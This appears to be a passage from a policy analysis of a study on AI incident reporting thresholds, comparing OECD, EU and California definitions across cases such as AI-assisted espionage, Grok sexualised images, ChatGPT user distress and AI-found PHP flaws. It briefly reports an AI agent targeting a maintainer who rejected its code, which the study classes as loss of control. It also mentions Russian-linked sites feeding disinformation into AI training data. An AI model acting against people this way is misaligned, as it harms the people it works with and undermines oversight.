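| Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school shooter | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
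| Russian-linked websites that fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

The discarded cases were serious. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities. AI might have provided a warning but did not cause the attack, so the case fails the first question. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

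The Moltbook alert is the kind of incident the near-miss question can catch. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which act like passwords for software. The harm was low, at level 2 or 3, but an attacker who found the same opening could have raised it to level 4 or 5.

Some of the other results are hard to derive from the questions. The espionage case escalated at once under the third question, but it involved no such weapon or theft of weights, and Anthropic still had enough control to disrupt the campaign. The agent that targeted a maintainer for rejecting its code led only to an alert, although the study classifies that case as loss of control. The researchers escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm only because they judged the combined harm of many small cases to be severe. So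 three of the five escalations seem to depend on judgement as much as on the written criteria.

### Why existing rules miss cases

Gomez and colleagues give four reasons why current rules miss some incidents. Most rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the danger but not its results. Most treat each incident separately, so they miss small harms that add up. Some legal thresholds are too vague for a developer to apply or too high to cover moderate harm. The rules are also written for events with a beginning and an end, which an ongoing harm does not have.

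The study traces all four to the way a trigger depends on definitions of harm, which in turn depend on data that somebody holds. Developers hold most of the early data and have the least reason to report it, which is the study's main argument for mandatory reporting.

However, even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered them. One audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 percent of the time. A government that collects reports only from AI companies should therefore expect to miss similar campaigns.

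The study's evidence is thin, as Gomez and colleagues partly acknowledge. They concede that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and decided whether each result was right. The cases also overlap slightly, because one entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, appears in both of the Russian cases.

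Ten cases can prove little about the scheme's accuracy, even if they were a random sample and independent judges agreed with all ten results. If the scheme's true error rate were e, the chance of ten correct results in a row would be (1 − e)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when e is about 0.26, so a scheme that gets a quarter of all cases wrong could still pass. The researchers picked the cases to cover particular kinds of risk, so even this bound does not strictly apply. The study is much better evidence that certain kinds of case cause trouble than that its criteria work.

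### Checking the study against the statutes

The study's main legal finding is that the OECD and EU definitions depend on harm that has already happened. This holds up, and Sidhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Gomez and colleagues themselves note the EU's exception for breaches of fundamental rights. They are also right that California's "single incident" wording has no rule for adding incidents together.

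The study's account of stolen weights, however, uses California's whistleblower wording instead of the wording of the developer's own duty to report. The two are easy to confuse, and a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), also seems to describe the reporting duty in terms closer to the whistleblower version. Correcting this strengthens the study's argument, because the developer's duty is even narrower than the study suggests.

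Two other statements are too strong. In California, a single injury from a loss of control is also a trigger, so the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are not the only ones. The clause on deceptive models is the only trigger in the two statutes compared that doesn't require confirmed harm, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has another in its rule on stolen weights.

The changes to Illinois and EU law in July 2026 came too late for the study, but they do not affect its four explanations.

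### Two large failures that did not involve AI

The software outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, and Delta Air Lines alone allegedly lost close to $500 million, according to a commentary from RUSI (2025), a defence institute in London. An average loss of $118 per computer would bring the total to $1 billion, so the financial harm was high. Casualties were very low, with no known deaths.

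Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours. Mint's *CrowdStrike is too big to fail* puts the company's customers at about 29,000, which averages to about 290 crashed computers each. Five technicians could repair that many in about 15 hours. Some customers, such as airlines and hospital groups, had far more machines, and not every customer was hit. Still, the average helps explain how a worldwide failure could strain a great many organisations without clearly overwhelming any country.

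The outage scores very high on spread. It was a common-mode failure, in which one supplier's mistake grounded flights, stopped trains and closed businesses that had no dealings with each other. Further losses passed along supply chains, though nobody seems to have measured them fully. For comparison, Mint's article describes a 2017 cyberattack that cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The article gives an estimate, by its writer and a colleague, that the disruption at Maersk may have cost the world economy more than $10 billion, over 30 times as much. The effect of the CrowdStrike outage on trust is unclear, because any loss of confidence in one supplier is hard to distinguish from ordinary anger about cancelled flights.

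British planners responded with a worse scenario, "digital resilience failure", one of seven risks that the government added to its register in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. In the scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting all shut down, and smartphones fail widely. Officials put the likelihood at anywhere from 1 percent to more than 25 percent. The matrix in the UK government's guide appears to place the risk in the middle of that range, at 5 to 25 percent over five years (roughly 1 to 6 percent a year), with an impact of 4 out of 5.

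The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The British guide attributes it to a "cascading voltage surge". When the voltage on a grid rises too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment. They then stop helping to hold the voltage down, so it rises further and more plants disconnect. In terms of the cascade formula, each failure caused more than one other.

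News reports linked fewer than ten deaths to the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which would put it in the lowest Dutch class for deaths. Both countries had power again in nearly all areas by the next morning, partly because Spain could draw on electricity from France and Morocco. Neither country could help the other much at first, because the same failure had struck both. The blackout therefore exceeded what the two countries could handle alone, but only for part of a day.

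The blackout in Spain and Portugal is the clearest case of spread among the six. The failure crossed a border through the grid and then stopped trains and phones. The British guide now warns that a national outage could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and the 2026 register draws on that blackout. The effect on trust is harder to judge. The Spanish government, the grid operator and the power companies publicly disagreed about who was to blame. Such disputes can increase alarm, but they do not show what the public thinks of the institutions involved.

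### Three cases that involved AI models

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The company detected and disrupted the campaign. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage depends on what the group stole, which victims of espionage seldom disclose. Anthropic coped in the sense that it could stop the activity on its own system, but it could not stop the group from switching to another. The campaign reached several countries because the attackers chose targets there. As far as is publicly known, no failure spread from one target to another.

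A low score on all four tests is misleading if the group gained lasting access to, say, a power grid. An assessor who looked only at the damage so far would miss that access because it would not have caused any yet. A fair assessor would rate the harm "unknown" rather than "low".

The mass creation of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was far more visible. Thousands of users who had no contact with one another made them of people who had not consented, including children. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, from a report by the research group AI Forensics, and also write of "millions of images". Even at the peak rate, two million images would take more than 12 days, so either production stayed near its peak for a long time or the total is less certain than the hourly rate.

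The people in the images were seriously harmed, but this barely registers on scales that measure harm in deaths and euros. Each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 in the study's scheme. The scheme also doesn't adjust for who the victim is, although images of children and adults are legally different. Gomez and colleagues suggest that it should.

Moderators, police and victims' organisations could hardly have kept up with the images. If a moderator needed one minute to check each one, 6,700 images an hour would occupy about 112 moderators at any moment, or some 335 people across three shifts. But the company could restrict the feature that produced the images, which would have reduced their number everywhere at once. The response was probably limited by the company's willingness to act, which a government cannot measure in advance. The images reached many countries without causing other systems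 to fail, and there is little evidence on whether people lost trust in anything beyond the company.

The figures on severe distress among ChatGPT users need the most care. Gomez and colleagues report that about 0.07 percent of weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but this appears to combine separate groups. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that another 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

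OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so the two groups come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people probably belong to both, so the total is between 1.2 million and 1.76 million, well over twice the study's figure.

None of these numbers measures how much harm ChatGPT did. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and any service with 800 million users will have many such people. Gomez and colleagues note reports of hospital admissions and deaths, but a count of users with symptoms cannot show how many would have fared better without the chatbot. Detection is also difficult when the condition is rare. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false positives a week, more than half the size of the smaller group.

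Other companies' figures do not help much. Anthropic's researchers looked at 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, with the share rising between late 2024 and late 2025. But they measured something different, and they counted conversations instead of people. So in the ChatGPT case, the reach is known to be enormous, but harm, capacity and trust are all unknown.

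### The PHP flaws as a near miss

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of the world's websites, by one security firm's estimate. In August 2026 the security company Calif, with help from an OpenAI model, found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Another firm, Wiz, found them independently some weeks later. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's developers kept the flaws confidential while they prepared a fix, but details leaked a day before the planned release. The fix came out on 21 October.

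The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the fix at once or take their systems offline. French authorities asked for local government websites to go offline, and dozens of British government services went offline. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the problem. The fourth question about spread covers this situation, where a repair needs something the failure has stopped.

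Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks before the public announcement and millions within a day or so, according to ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’* (2026). One automated scanner can make thousands of attempts, so these figures don't show how many attackers there were. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. The flaws had proved harder to exploit on a live system than in a demonstration, and some experts now considered the threat overblown.

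That may be unfair to the people who raised the alarm. Attackers had fewer targets because many organisations had installed the fix or shut down their sites, and nobody knows how many break-ins this prevented. The consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but warned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

The direct harm so far is therefore low, but the potential for spread was as high as in the CrowdStrike outage. The capacity to repair was strained. Customers of shared hosting services had to wait for their providers, older versions of PHP got no official fix, and many teams could not tell whether they were safe even after installing a fix. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that about 28 percent of the government's technology is outdated, and that trying to fix such systems can cause outages.

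Something like this may have happened at the NSA in November, when its classified network went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed systems that had failed to restart after PHP updates. The NSA described the cause as routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, updates made as a precaution did more visible damage there than any attacker had.

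Under Gomez and colleagues' scheme, the PHP case would lead to an alert on the near-miss question, but only if it passed the first question. The flaws were in PHP before any model found them, and ITPro quotes Card as saying that a human decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. An assessor could reasonably conclude that AI did not cause the danger and discard the case. Another could argue that two firms found the same flaws with AI within weeks, so attackers with similar models might soon have found them too. The second view seems stronger, but the study's criteria do not settle the question.

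### The verdicts side by side

The last three columns of this table show whether each incident fits the wording of a definition. Some of the incidents happened before the relevant rules took effect, so the columns do not show whether a company broke the law.

| Incident | Harm | Capacity | Spread | Trust | OECD's AI disaster | EU's serious incident | California's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
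| CrowdStrike outage | High in money, no known deaths | Strained | Very high | Unclear | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Iberian blackout | Few deaths, cost uncertain | Briefly exceeded | Very high | Unclear | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AI-assisted espionage | Unknown | Coped, as far as known | Several countries, no known cascade | Unknown | No | Possibly | Not on known facts |
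| Grok images | Serious, poorly measured | Overwhelmed unless the company acts | Wide reach, no cascade | Unclear | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | Unknown | Unknown | Wide reach, no cascade | Unknown | Not shown | Individual cases only | No |
| PHP flaws | Low so far | Strained | Very high potential, low in fact | Unclear | No, perhaps a hazard | No | No |

None of the AI definitions applies to the two incidents that disrupted society most, because the definitions cover only AI. "Not applicable" therefore doesn't mean "harmless". If an AI system had caused the blackout, the deaths would have made it a serious incident under the EU's definition, and the disruption of two societies would have made it an AI disaster under the OECD's. The blackout would probably still have missed California's thresholds, because far fewer than 50 people died and most of the cost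 was lost business rather than damaged property. The California law would also have required the system to have acted in one of the ways it lists.

The columns differ most clearly for Grok. Sexual images of people who did not consent very probably fall under the EU's category for fundamental rights. California and New York count only casualties and property, so the number of images does not matter there. Under the OECD's definitions, the images may well be a *serious AI incident* but not a disaster, because nothing suggests they disrupted the functioning of a community or society.

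Whether the espionage campaign meets the EU's test depends on what the attackers took. Theft of personal data from a European organisation could put it in the rights category, while theft of engineering plans might not fit any category. California's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but people ran this campaign, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

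The ChatGPT figures show that the definitions count different things. Under the EU definition, one death can count as a serious incident if a chatbot contributed to it, but a weekly percentage of users is not an incident. The OECD's looser wording could cover an ongoing harm, but only if someone showed that ChatGPT caused it and that it disrupted a community. California's definition requires a "single incident", so the cases can't be added together.

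The OECD's answer on the PHP flaws differs slightly from the other two because it has a separate class for hazards. The EU's definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but the models that found the flaws did what the researchers asked. The shutdowns that followed were also reversible.

Gomez and colleagues escalated the espionage, the Grok images and the psychological harm, yet none of the three is clearly an AI disaster in the OECD's sense. This is possible because a harm can require several countries to cooperate long before it threatens any one of them. In many countries, though, no law would require such incidents to be reported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for reporting duties that match the OECD's definition of a serious incident. It counts 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia and 44 in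 the United Kingdom, but only two in each country on reporting serious incidents.

### Hindsight and missing data

The verdict on PHP changed the most over time. On 21 October a security engineer at the foundation that supports PHP called the flaws PHP's most serious problem in more than a decade, and an assessor that day would have been right to prepare for widespread break-ins. By mid-November the same assessor would have recorded a near miss. The decision to take sites offline still has to be judged by what people knew in October. There seems to be no published total for the cost of the shutdowns, so assessors cannot yet apply the rule that compares the cost of an alert with the loss it averts.

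The CrowdStrike outage looks more serious in hindsight, at least in Britain, where planners now treat that kind of outage as a separate risk. Hindsight mainly clarified the cause of the blackout.

The espionage and ChatGPT verdicts depend on data that outsiders do not have. A list of what the hackers took could move the espionage case from "unknown" to almost any level of harm. For ChatGPT, the most useful evidence would come from comparing similar users and non-users over time, since a larger count of users in distress would not settle the question.

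The trust column has the weakest evidence because none of the six cases has surveys from before and after the incident. The American outages of November 2026 show how much impressions can differ from records. A nationwide halt to flights, failures at banks and trouble with Microsoft's services came close together, soon after the PHP scare, and many people suspected a connection. CBS News traced the halt to overloaded routers, not PHP. Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compared that week's outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). However, a count of outages can give a grounded national air fleet the same weight as one company's broken website.
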